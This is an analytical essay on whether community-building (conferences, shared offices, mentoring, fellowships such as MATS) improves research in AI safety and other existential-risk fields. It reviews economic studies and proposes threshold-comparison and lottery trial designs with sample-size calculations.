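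Campos and colleagues considered two reasons for this. Conferences might introduce better-matched collaborators, or they might let existing co-authors meet and improve their work. If the second were important, the cancellation should have done most harm to papers with two or more authors due to attend in New Orleans, but it did not detectably harm them more than papers with only one. They also measured cliquishness, meaning how likely a person's co-authors were to have written with one another. It fell less after the cancelled conference than expected from the other years, so conferences may help people find collaborators outside their usual circle. This result is less secure, because it is statistically significant only when the analysis excludes people who went to both conferences.

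Conferences can also help people hear about work they don't collaborate on. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the same cancellation to study 29,000 articles. Presenting an article raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. This is evidence that conferences spread results, but not that they improve criticism.

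### Moving next door

Proximity may matter more than an occasional meeting, because neighbours have many chances to talk. A university spent 17 years removing asbestos from its Jussieu campus in Paris. When a laboratory's turn for renovation came, it had to move to whatever space was free and had little say in where, as the economist Matt Clancy explains in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. The moves gave laboratories new neighbours and separated them from old ones for reasons unrelated to their research. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used these moves to study the effects of being neighbours.

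Two laboratories were about 3.5 times as likely to collaborate when they shared a location. Most of this effect came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Laboratories that were separated by the moves did not collaborate less afterwards. Clancy argues from this that being close matters a great deal for starting a working relationship but much less for keeping one going.

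If he is right, a funder who wants new collaborations could pay for visits of a few months instead of a permanent office. Visitors who found partners could go home and continue by video call. A permanent office would still have uses, such as letting people meet newcomers as they arrive, but its long-standing members would gain little more from sharing it. Boudreau and colleagues similarly think that technology has made it easy to carry out a project at a distance, but that finding a partner still depends on meeting face to face.

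Catalini also found that proximity influenced the questions people studied. Neighbouring laboratories became more alike in their topics and in the papers they cited, while separated ones became less so. Proximity could therefore change the share of research that addresses important questions, as well as the amount of research produced. A biosecurity group that moves in beside people who better understand the main dangers may drop a less useful project, but it may just as easily adopt its neighbours' mistakes if their judgement is poor.

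Distance may be a smaller obstacle to collaboration than it was, judging by earlier changes in communication and travel. Campos and colleagues cite two studies in which the arrival of Bitnet, a forerunner of the internet, substantially increased collaboration between universities. In another study they cite, the boost to a researcher's output from working at a top university shrank over the same period, as researchers came to rely less on nearby colleagues as co-authors. Cheaper flights also increased collaboration. Yet a survey they cite found that most collaborations are still between people who work, or once worked, in the same place. These studies are mostly of researchers who already had posts and reputations, so they don't show whether an online fellowship would help a beginner find a partner as well as one in Berkeley would.

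### Losing collaborators, neighbours and teachers

Meetings and moves show how people find one another. To learn what a colleague is worth once found, economists have studied sudden losses. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, in *Superstar Extinction* (2010), examined what happened to the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover. Closeness in subject mattered more than closeness on the map, so co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas more than a familiar face in the building. (Outsiders to the star's circle responded differently, by moving into the subject.)

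A fall of 5 to 8 percent is modest for each person but can add up. Suppose a senior alignment researcher has ten regular co-authors who each produce as much as an average member of the field, and the same figures apply. If the senior researcher left, the co-authors' combined output would fall by half to four-fifths of what an average researcher produces in a year. Helping the senior researcher to stay could therefore preserve, besides their own work, nearly as much output as recruiting one more average researcher would add. This supports the retention route, provided that the person's work is good and people want to build on it.

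Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger disruption. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities, and mathematics lost about 18 percent of its professors. Some departments lost several of their best people, while others lost nobody. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, using records from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that losing colleagues from their own department, even very distinguished ones, made them less productive.

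Doctoral students suffered much more. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger compared mathematics students from departments that had lost good professors with students from departments that hadn't. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality, roughly the distance from an average department to the edge of the top sixth, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10.

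Waldinger's two findings are compatible if established professors depended less on people nearby than doctoral students did. A professor had finished training, had a research programme and could write to specialists in other cities, and so could continue doing research after losing a colleague. A doctoral student needed somebody nearby to suggest a problem, explain methods and say when a proof was wrong. Students could not get this help by post, and losing it affected them for decades.

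The lack of an effect on neighbours is also compatible with the harm to co-authors, because most neighbours don't work together. In a department of 20 that loses one professor, two of the remaining 19 might have been his collaborators. If each becomes 10 percent less productive, the department's average output per person falls by only about 1 percent, too little to distinguish from an ordinary bad year. Waldinger looked at co-authors separately in an early working-paper version of his study. Losing one of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about an eighth in physics and a sixth in chemistry.

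Catalini's findings on laboratories may fit the same account. Being neighbours made collaboration more likely, though still uncommon, and neighbours became useful when they collaborated. The value of a shared office would then come from a few partnerships rather than a general improvement from having clever people nearby.

Waldinger's results have other possible explanations. The dismissals freed up professorships, equipment and budgets, and the professors who stayed may have gained enough from these to offset the loss of good colleagues. In the study of students, he measured the quality of the whole faculty, not of each student's own supervisor. Some of the benefit may have come from lectures, seminars or help from other professors, so the results are evidence for the value of good teaching in general, not only of one-to-one mentorship.

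A randomised trial provides direct evidence on mentoring. Blau and colleagues (2010) studied a workshop in which senior economists advised small groups of female assistant professors on their research and careers. Campos and colleagues compare it to a small conference. More women applied than the workshop could take, so the organisers chose participants at random. Five years later, the first group to attend had on average three more publications and 0.4 more major federal research grants than applicants who had not got a place. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal.

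That is a surprisingly large effect for a short workshop, and it comes from a single early cohort. The combined effect for the first two cohorts after three years was smaller but still significant. Even so, this trial is the closest of these studies to a research fellowship. It selected randomly among applicants, gave them advice from experienced mentors, and counted what they produced in the following years, as a test of the training route should.

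MATS alumni, by contrast, credited their peers somewhat more often than their mentors. They may be right about their own case, since fellows in a cohort often work on related problems and see far more of each other than professors in neighbouring offices do. But people also tend to enjoy the company of peers more than that of supervisors, which could affect their survey answers.

### How far the results carry over

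The results on mentors probably carry over best, because most people who enter existential-risk programmes are students, recent graduates or people changing careers. They have more in common with Waldinger's doctoral students and the assistant professors in the mentoring trial than with the German professors of 1933. But these studies compare better guidance with worse, or some guidance with none. Neither tested what happens when a fellowship grows by giving each mentor ten fellows instead of three. If Kidd is right that mentors are scarcer than money, many programmes will have to grow this way, and the benefit per fellow may shrink as they do.

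Meetings are harder to judge. Boudreau and colleagues describe Harvard as a best case, meaning that people there could already find one another easily. They worked in the same city and had an online directory of everyone's publications. Introductions should help more where people lack these advantages. Lane and colleagues also call the setting a best case, but because they think a selective university and a carefully structured event gave each introduction an unusually good chance of leading to a paper. Both could be true, in which case a retreat for people from ten countries might start more partnerships than the Harvard symposium did, while a smaller share of them produce anything.

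The size of the field also has mixed effects. In Berkeley, many AI safety researchers who work on the same problem will already know each other, so another evening together would add little for them. A student in a city with no AI safety group may know nobody in the field. If so, organisers could get more from an event by inviting mostly people who are new to the field or have just changed subject, along with a few experienced people whose interests partly overlap with theirs. Inviting the best-connected researchers instead would make the event more impressive but perhaps less useful.

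Political scientists who missed the New Orleans meeting could still find co-authors in their own departments or at many other conferences. Someone who misses the only biosecurity workshop of the year may have no equally good alternative, so losing a meeting should do more harm in a small field than it did in political science. Forums should reduce that harm, because they let alignment researchers follow one another's work all year. We don't know which effect is larger, and the answer could differ between AI safety, which has many programmes, and a field such as food supply after a nuclear war, which has few.

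Having few funders could also strengthen the effect on people's choice of topic. The Harvard symposium came with $800,000 for work on imaging, and same-room pairs went on to publish more in imaging journals. All attendees could apply for the money, so it can't explain the difference between rooms, but it gave them a reason to take imaging seriously. If a funder that pays for most of a field runs a retreat on one research agenda, participants have the same reason to talk to one another about it, and a further reason to adopt it, since they may have nobody else to ask for a salary. The organisers might then credit the retreat with new projects on that agenda that the funding would have produced anyway.

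Rivalry in existential-risk fields might be weaker or stronger than at Harvard. Lane and colleagues warn that the life sciences are very competitive, because most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. People who want to prevent a catastrophe should care less about who gets the credit, and may be glad to learn that someone else has solved their problem. But they also apply to the same few funders, and two teams with nearly identical proposals have reason to keep quiet about them.

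Most of the studies of colleagues measure what happens when people leave, whereas community-building mainly brings people in. The gain from adding a colleague need not equal the harm from losing one. A department can adjust slowly to newcomers, or the newcomers may compete for posts with the people already there, as Soviet mathematicians did when they arrived in America. The mentoring trial and, in a smaller way, the Harvard experiment avoid this problem because they added something.

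Campos and colleagues judged papers by journal rankings, which would also be little use for alignment research that appears only on forums. A more serious limitation is that none of these studies measures whether the papers were right or whether anyone acted on them.

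## What study would show whether a better community produces better research?

For the 2026 audit of AI safety talent programmes, an evaluation specialist who was new to the field reviewed what 17 programmes had published about their results. The 17 included MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and the ERA Fellowship.

| What the auditor looked for | Programmes out of 17 that published it |
|---|---|
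| Results for any comparison group, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcomes chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate of the survey behind the programme's claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside the main figure | 2 |

Some of the most impressive figures were the hardest to check. BlueDot reported that 25 percent of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but did not say what makes a role impactful or how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, a research programme, reported only in its recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security.

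The auditor noticed that the programmes with the most money tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, one of the poorer programmes, was the only one that had paid for an outside evaluation and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had commissioned it because its fundraising had largely failed, and that richer programmes had less reason to do so. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and might judge a programme better than an outsider who knows less about the field. He may be right, but nobody else can check those investigations or learn from them. Another commenter pointed out that a grantmaker tries to find the best grant available, which is different from measuring what a programme achieved.

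ML4Good, which was not among the 17, published its own impact assessment after reading the audit. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats. The organisers hope to add a comparison group for their next cohort.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

The auditor proposed a threshold comparison, which compares applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed. The assumption is that applicants with such close scores hardly differ, so luck decided which of them got a place. The programmes could carry out this study with data they already hold, since they turn away most applicants and keep their scores and contact details.

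A hypothetical fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Two years later, a researcher looks up who has published. Among rejected applicants, the share who have published rises steadily with the score, from 20 percent at 50 points to 30 percent at 60, which suggests that 40 percent would have published at 70 without the fellowship. Among fellows, the share is 55 percent at 70 and 65 percent at 80. The estimated effect of the fellowship is the difference at the cut-off between 40 and 55 percent, or 15 percentage points. Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would give a far larger gap. If the fellows averaged 80 points and the rejected applicants 55, the shares would be 65 and 25 percent, and 25 of the 40 percentage points between them would be a selection effect.

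Even without the fellowship, people in this example who scored 70 to 75 would have published about five percentage points more often than people who scored 65 to 70. The researcher therefore fits a line to the data on each side of 70 and measures the gap between the lines at exactly 70.

The method works best when scores are noisy. The auditor cites a senior researcher's assessment of 60 junior AI safety researchers, which compared early ratings of their promise with later ones. The average barely changed, but individual ratings changed with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, so someone who started at 7 might easily have ended at 6 or 8. The two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". The method fails if staff adjust scores to admit people they like. An unusually large number of applicants with exactly 70 points would suggest that this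 had happened.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) applied the method to early-career research grants in the Netherlands. Applicants just above the cut-off received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those just below it. This is a large effect on careers, but it is weak evidence about the quality of their research, because committees may give grants to people because they have won grants before.

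Leaf, which runs programmes for exceptional teenagers, has made a simpler comparison of this kind. According to *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, 755 people applied for its 2023 residential fellowship. Three months after the programme, Leaf and a collaborator compared the accepted applicants with those Leaf had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. They found some positive changes, but fewer than Leaf had hoped for given the cost. Leaf decided to stop prioritising residential programmes and turned to online fellowships, which cost about £250 per fellow who completed one. However, it judged these by the number of applications and participants' reports about themselves, which is a much easier test to pass.

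A threshold comparison also needs a cut-off that decides who gets in. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS received about 2,200 applications and passed roughly the top 600 to mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted. Comparing people just above and just below 600th place would be nearly useless, because mentors almost never chose anybody from the bottom of the 600. Suppose reaching the mentors raised an applicant's chance of a place from zero to 3 percent. Even if the fellowship made participants 15 percentage points more likely to publish, the publication rate among everyone just above the line would rise by less than half a point. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* also describes exceptions that let some people through despite their scores. A researcher could instead use the mentors' rankings and compare the last person each mentor took with the next one on the list.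 About 63 people were on the waiting list that summer, so there were plenty of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

### Drawing lots

A lottery trial works like the running club's draw from a hat. The staff reject the applicants they consider unsuitable, may admit a few they are sure about, and then draw lots among the rest. If 120 people of about equal promise compete for 60 places, the study follows all 120, including winners who turn the place down. The comparison excludes anyone admitted without a draw.

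The number of people a trial needs depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For a yes-or-no outcome:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who would succeed without the programme, and p₂ is the share who would succeed with it. The 7.85 comes from the two conventions. If a fellowship raises the share who publish from 40 to 55 percent, the formula gives 170 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 173.

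If the outcome is a rare major result and the fellowship doubles its frequency from 2 to 4 percent, the trial needs about 1,140 people per group. Even then, the researchers would be comparing only about 23 successes with 46.

A large programme could run the smaller trial. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75 percent of the fellows who stayed for a second phase had published in some form, and 57 percent of those had a conference acceptance. About 43 percent of all the second-phase fellows therefore had an acceptance, so a rate near 40 percent is realistic, though it would probably be lower among people without the fellowship. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager* describes an AI governance fellowship that takes 60 to 70 people twice a year and accepts about 0.5 percent of applicants, which implies at least 12,000 applicants each time. If GovAI drew all its places from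 a shortlist twice as long as the cohort, it would have enough people after three cohorts, or about a year and a half. LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time, would need at least eleven cohorts.

No single programme could test the rare outcome soon. MATS, with about 120 fellows per cohort, would need ten cohorts even if it assigned every place by lottery.

A threshold comparison needs more people than a lottery because high scores and places in the programme go together, which makes their effects harder to separate. If scores are evenly spread around the cut-off, it takes about four times as many people, or about 690 on each side, to detect the rise from 40 to 55 percent. The auditor therefore suggests pooling data from several programmes, which could show whether fellowships of this type help but not which ones help most.

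Rejected applicants also find other opportunities. Horizon, which places people in policy jobs, invites its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington, and many people who miss one fellowship get into another. If 60 percent of the people who lost a lottery found an equally good fellowship elsewhere, 49 percent of them would publish instead of 40. The difference between the groups would then be six points, and detecting it would take about 1,085 people per group. Even a trial that large wouldn't show what the field would lose if all its fellowships closed.

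### Would somebody else have got the job?

Even if lottery winners more often find jobs in AI safety, they may be taking posts that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. Economists call this displacement, and none of the 17 programmes had published evidence on it. The closest the auditor found was a note from 80,000 Hours about 15 people it had helped organisations recruit, whom those organisations had not otherwise been considering.

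The winners may even take jobs from the losers. If 100 lottery winners and 100 losers were the only applicants for 20 jobs, each group would fill ten without the fellowship. If the fellowship helped the winners fill 14, the losers would fill only six. The trial would find that the fellowship raised employment by eight percentage points, although the number of people working in the field hadn't changed.

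*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the number who worked full-time in AI safety in 2025. The paper also reports a shortage of senior mentors, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can build organisations. Displacement is therefore probably common in junior research posts and rarer in the roles with shortages. When employers hire someone from either group, researchers could ask them who else was in the final round and what they would have done without this candidate. The answers would be guesses, but employers are better placed to guess than fellows. Researchers could also record how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them.

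### Opening groups and offices in random order

A study can't exclude individuals from some activities. A university group is open to every student who turns up, and an office changes the city around it. A funder that plans to open several groups or offices can instead randomize the order in which they open, and compare the places that already have one with those still waiting.

Suppose a funder has money for offices in 12 cities but can set up only four a year. In the first four cities, researchers wrote an average of 10 good papers per city in the year before the offices opened and 16 in the year after. Over the same period, the average in the eight waiting cities rose from 10 to 13. Because the field was also growing in cities without offices, the offices' estimated effect is three extra papers per city instead of six.

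Researchers may move from a waiting city to one with an office, which would make the office look productive even if nobody worked any better. The study should therefore count people in the city where they lived before the draw. It should also not compare later cities with those whose offices have already opened, because an office's effects may continue for years. By the third year, however, no city is still waiting. A staggered opening can show whether people start giving one another more advice, but the comparison may end before their research changes.

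### Decisions to make before seeing the results

Researchers should publish the outcomes they will measure and their method of analysis in advance, as Animal Advocacy Careers did. If a programme does nothing and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one apparent success. For fellowships, the auditor suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, and publication as the second. Both can be measured without a survey, but they concern careers and output. A study of research quality should instead use blind ratings of each person's best recent work as its main outcome.

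Registration is harder to enforce when the data already exist. One commenter warned that a programme could privately analyse its old application data with an AI model, and share the data with an independent researcher only if the results were flattering. Programmes could prevent this by agreeing to take part, and to publish the results whatever they show, before anyone links the scores to later careers. An outside team should then do the linking.

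To keep the raters from knowing who got a place, an assistant would have to remove names and acknowledgements from papers, and mentions of the fellowship from CVs. Some raters will still recognise the work, so it helps to ask the raters to guess which group each author was in. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

Rejected applicants have little reason to reply to a survey, and a program's effect on who replies can be mistaken for an effect on careers, as happened in the Animal Advocacy Careers trials. Researchers should look up every applicant's jobs and papers in public sources, searching as thoroughly for those who were rejected as for those who were accepted. They could also pay rejected applicants to send a recent piece of work. One commenter suggested paying $50 for completing a survey.

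The auditor also notes that applicants supplied their data for an admission decision, not for a study. A programme needs their consent or a documented legal basis to use the data, and should remove names before the analysis. A consent tick-box on the application form would avoid the problem in future.

### The objections

Kidd raised several practical objections to randomising places at MATS. Mentors choose the fellows and give their time for free, he wrote, and the best of them want to work only with the best applicants. MATS can't force a mentor to take someone, and it would lose mentors if it tried.

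Mentors could keep this choice under a lottery. Each mentor could pick freely until one place was left, then name two people they would be equally happy to supervise and toss a coin to choose between them. If 60 mentors did this in each of three cohorts, the trial would have 180 people per group, slightly more than the 173 it needs. Mentors who had a clear favourite could skip the draw.

Kidd also argued that MATS's most valuable results, such as new organisations and research that defines a field, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. He expects human-level AI within a few years, so he thinks that every cohort counts and that slightly worse fellows could waste the time of people who are very hard to replace. The auditor replied that this favours studying past cohorts, because their results have had time to appear and the study wouldn't affect anyone's admission. The reply seems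 right for the threshold comparison, but it doesn't answer the objection to a lottery, although choosing at random between two people whom a mentor considers equal should do very little harm.

When somebody asked what MATS would gain from a trial, Kidd guessed that it might help compare fellowships with other ways of spending money, but he thought most of those already had enough funding. If he is right, even a clear result might change nothing. Another commenter said a trial would also show what kind of help the fellowship gives. For example, if it got people jobs sooner but not better ones, MATS could redesign it. Leaf's experience suggests that a disappointing comparison can change an organisation's plans.

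Several people worried that a lottery is unfair, since the strongest applicant could lose. One commenter replied that the ranking among good applicants is mostly noise, and that it can be fairer to admit this in advance. The losers could receive a certificate stating that they qualified but lost the draw. This would reduce the harm to their careers, but it would also give them part of what a fellowship offers, so the measured effect would be smaller.

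An ML4Good organiser objects that these studies leave out the people the programme is mostly for. In a bootcamp of 15, the organiser expects the best three to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Those three are never near the cut-off, so comparing applicants just above and below it misses them, and so does any lottery among near-equal applicants.

The auditor answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the cut-off. Neither side has data, and the auditor's reply is weaker than it sounds. If a bootcamp raises an exceptional researcher's lifetime contribution from 100 to 110 and an ordinary participant's from 1 to 2, it doubles the ordinary participant's contribution but adds ten times as much through the exceptional one. A study of people near the cut-off is best suited to deciding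 whether a programme should grow from 60 places to 70. To study the strongest applicants, a programme could admit them all and draw lots to decide who starts now and who starts in the next cohort. This would give a comparison lasting a few months, but it would delay some of the people whom Kidd least wants to delay.

### Varying the community

Awarding places on a programme by lottery can test whether the programme improves research, but not whether the wider community does. A fellowship, for example, gives winners money, a mentor, a line on their CV and many new colleagues, and any of these could explain better work. The losers still read the same forums and go to the same conferences, so whatever the wider community does for researchers, it does for both groups. Comparing them can't detect that effect, even if it is large.

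To test whether a better community produces better research, researchers have to change how people are connected, how they criticise one another or how they share what they know, while keeping everything else the same. They could give everyone in the study the same stipend and training, and randomly vary one aspect of how participants interact with other people.

Introductions are easy to randomise. Effective Altruism Forum user calebp wrote after an Effective Altruism Global conference in New York that friends there commonly have 10 to 15 half-hour one-to-one meetings a day. Organisers could assign a few of these at random. For each attendee, they would list eight people with overlapping interests whom the attendee hasn't met, then randomly pick four to introduce. With 400 attendees, this would produce 800 introduced pairs and 800 equally suitable pairs who were not introduced. If an introduction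 raised the chance of a joint project from 1 to 3 percent, about 770 pairs of each kind would be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more because each person belongs to several pairs.

New projects would show only that introductions change who works with whom, as in the Harvard room experiment. A second draw should therefore decide whether each attendee gets any arranged introductions, so that judges can compare the two groups' best work a year or two later. The same approach could test calebp's preference for about five meetings a day, half of them arranged after the conference has begun.

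A shared office could assign desks by lottery every six months, with exceptions for teams that need to sit together. In an office of 60 people where everyone has four close neighbours, each draw creates 120 neighbouring pairs out of a possible 1,770. Researchers would record who comments on whose drafts, who changes topic, and how outside judges rate the work. One office is too small to detect anything but a large effect on research quality, though the study could provide some evidence about advice within a year.

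Feedback is probably the part of a community that is cheapest and quickest to test. In a trial, authors submit drafts, and a randomly chosen half receive comments from three knowledgeable readers within a week. Everyone then has a month to revise. Judges who don't know which authors received comments rate the revised papers, after which the other authors get their comments too. To detect an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, which would move an average paper to about the 62nd percentile, the trial needs about 175 drafts per group if the judges are perfectly consistent. If they agree only as well as the NeurIPS committees did in 2014, it needs about 320 per group.

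Comments on a finished draft come too late to affect the choice of question. A second version of the trial could therefore offer comments on research proposals. It could record how many projects people abandon and whether the judges think those projects were the right ones to drop. It should also count the hours the commenters spend, because they could have used that time for their own research.

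### When the effects spread

An author who receives good criticism may pass the advice on to a colleague in the control group. This is a spillover, an effect on someone who didn't take part in the activity. The colleague's paper improves, the difference between the groups shrinks, and the trial underestimates the effect of the feedback. This is a serious problem for a study of community, because much of a community's purpose is to spread knowledge to people who didn't take part. Spillovers can also make an effect look too large, as when fellows take jobs that would otherwise have gone to applicants who lost the draw.

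One study could randomise whole university groups. Half could receive a trained organiser who runs a weekly session for criticising members' work and collects anonymous objections to the group's favourite ideas. The other half would receive the same amount of money for ordinary meetings. Because whole groups are randomised, the measured effect would include the effect of advice that members pass on to each other.

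The cost is a loss of information. Members of a group resemble one another because they share an organiser, a university and each other's opinions, so the tenth member adds less to what we know than the first. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the within-group correlation, which is 0 if members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical:

effective number of people = total people ÷ [1 + (group size − 1) × correlation]

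If outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.1, a trial with 20 groups of 15 people would be about as informative as one with 125 unrelated people (300 ÷ 2.4, where 2.4 is 1 + 14 × 0.1). With ten groups on each side, the publication rate would need to rise from 40 percent to about 64 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Having the same chance of detecting a rise to 55 percent would take about 56 groups in total.

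Adding groups would help much more than enlarging them. Doubling all 20 groups to 30 people would raise the effective sample size from 125 to 154, whereas adding another 20 groups of 15 would raise it to 250. ML4Good (2026) announced four eight-day residential bootcamps in Europe for one summer. These would suit such a trial because participants live together and have little contact with the other bootcamps. But at four a summer, reaching 20 would take five years, so several organisations would have to test the same change together.

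A trial can also measure spillovers directly by randomizing twice, first among groups and then among the people in them. In some groups nobody receives outside criticism of their drafts, while in the others a random half do. Suppose that 40 percent of people publish in the groups without criticism, while in the other groups 50 percent of those who receive it publish, as do 45 percent of those who don't. Comparing people only within the second set of groups would suggest a gain of five percentage points. Comparing them with the groups without criticism shows that recipients gained ten points and the other members of their groups gained five. Nobody seems to have tried this in an existential-risk field, although it would test the claim that a community improves the work of everyone in it.

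### Results that would count against the claim

The first two designs below test whether a programme improves research. The staggered opening tests a group or office as a whole, including its money and space, and the other four test particular features of a community.

| Design | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Threshold comparison | The quality of people's work rises smoothly with their application score, with no jump at the cut-off |
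| Lottery trial | Blind judges rate the losers' best work as highly as the winners' |
| Staggered opening | Research improves as fast in the places still waiting as in those that have opened |
| Random introductions | People with extra introductions find new partners, but their work is no better |
| Random desks | Neighbours exchange advice and adopt one another's topics, but judges don't rate their work more highly |
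| Random feedback | Judges rate the revised papers of both groups equally, and authors who got comments on proposals are no better at dropping weak ones |
| Group-level trial | Members criticise one another more and dissent more openly, but neither the quality of their research nor their choice of questions improves |

The four community designs can test how a community affects research only if they first change the community. If the weekly criticism sessions are so polite that nobody criticises anything, and research stays the same, the trial has shown that the sessions failed, but not that criticism is useless. Researchers should measure advice and dissent as well as research. Only a trial that clearly improves advice and dissent without improving research counts against the claim that a better community produces better research.

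A small trial that finds no effect isn't strong evidence that there is none. Suppose a trial has two groups of 173 people, and 40 percent of each group publish. The estimated effect is zero, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so a gain of 15 points is very unlikely but a gain of five is quite possible. Before the trial starts, the funder should decide the smallest gain worth paying for. If that is five points, the trial needs about 1,530 people in each group, and a smaller one could be inconclusive.

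## Does community-building take people and money away from direct work?

A researcher who spends a year organising a fellowship does a year less research, and the fellowship's mentors lose some of their research time too. The field gains only if the people they bring in do more research than the organisers and mentors gave up.

### The multiplier argument

Bergal expects community-building to give the field much more than it takes from direct work, because someone who persuades an equally talented friend to do direct work for life almost doubles their own contribution. This argument holds only if such friends are easy enough to persuade and the recruiter's own direct work would not have been worth more.

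Bergal's evidence, mainly career histories and the funder's survey, is about persuading people to join the field. Bergal admits to having no rigorous method for valuing the direct work given up, but judges that many of the marginal hires at organisations such as Apollo, Redwood, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams could found a community-building organisation, or help to shape one early on, and would do more good there.

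A marginal hire is the person an organisation could most easily do without. If that person leaves to run a fellowship, the organisation hires the runner-up, who may be nearly as good, so direct work loses little. But the same reasoning weakens the case for recruiting. If the runner-up is nearly as good, the field already has enough people who want that job, and a fellowship that trains ten more adds little. Bergal's claim is therefore most convincing if junior researchers are plentiful while mentors, managers and founders are scarce, and if the new programmes produce people for those scarce roles, though most existing fellowships train junior researchers.

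Bergal asked several people who don't work in community-building for their views. Buck Shlegeris didn't know how many of these hires could found such an organisation, but said that those who could should strongly consider it. He described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more technical research done, and found it very unclear which had worked better. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the field does too little community-building. He put more weight on having people in direct work spend more of their time on it, because he thinks each kind of work helps the other. A researcher who mentors one day a week still does research on the other four, so the field loses less research than if they changed careers.

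These opinions come from people who know the field well, but Bergal chose whom to ask, and two of the four work at Coefficient Giving. Bergal's own estimate has also changed. In 2021, Bergal split work time evenly between technical grants and community-building, and judged the community-building team to be several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. Bergal now thinks the opportunities in technical research are significantly better than they were then.

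### A worked example

Suppose a researcher spends a year running a programme for 30 people, and six of them enter the field two years sooner because of it. Three of the six take posts that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, and each of the six is half as productive as the organiser.

gain = 6 people × ½ (displacement) × ½ (productivity) × 2 years = 3 researcher-years

Running the programme takes the organiser away from direct work for a year, and what they would have produced in that year is counted as one researcher-year. The programme also takes up mentors' time. If the mentors are as productive as the organiser, the programme's net effect on direct work depends on how long they spend with each participant.

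| Researcher-years | Mentoring takes 0.1 year each (about five weeks) | Mentoring takes 0.05 year each |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser's time | 1 | 1 |
| Mentors' time for 30 people | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total cost | 4 | 2.5 |
| Gain from earlier entry | 3 | 3 |
| Net result | −1 | +0.5 |

The programme breaks even at about three and a half weeks of mentoring per participant. An organiser could reduce mentoring time below that by having mentors teach in groups, but the participants might then learn less, and fewer than six might enter the field. The mentors may also be better researchers than the organiser. If they are twice as productive, the field loses the equivalent of six researcher-years instead of three when each participant gets five weeks of mentoring.

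Participants also do research for their mentors. A fellow who runs an experiment that the mentor had already planned makes up for some of the time the mentor spends on supervision. If each of the 30 does work that would have taken a mentor 0.05 of a year, the programme gains 1.5 researcher-years, and the version that lost one researcher-year now gains half of one. This may be partly why mentors volunteer. Kidd has said that MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 percent of those who offered for its winter 2026 programme. People would be unlikely to compete to supervise fellows if they expected to get nothing from it, although some may do it out of duty or to find future staff.

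The example differs from Bergal's argument mainly in its two-year figure. If the six would never have entered the field otherwise and each stays for ten years, the gain is 15 researcher-years, and the programme is worth running even with five weeks of mentoring each. Kidd's view that MATS mostly helps people become competent sooner is closer to the two-year case. Programmes that introduce students to the subject might be closer to the ten-year case, but we can't tell from the surveys how many of those students would have found it anyway.

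### How community-building crowds out direct work

The field loses least when its organisers would have been mediocre researchers. Bergal thinks programmes and events suit people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled and good at operations, and many excellent researchers are none of these. But someone with all three qualities might otherwise have founded a research organisation, in which case the field loses much more than one researcher's output. Starting small limits the loss. Full-time students started MATS, for example, so at first it took hardly any research away from the field.

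Money spent on a course reduces direct work only if the funder would otherwise have paid for research. When funders have more money than good research proposals, the course displaces very little research. One commenter on Bergal's essay expected donors connected with Anthropic to bring far more money into AI safety soon, making good people and projects the main shortage. That would strengthen the case for community-building, though money can't produce experienced mentors quickly.

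Newcomers can also crowd out people already in the field if the number of posts doesn't grow. Many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effect on American mathematicians in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Americans whose specialities overlapped with those of the Soviets became less productive and were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the Americans' lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

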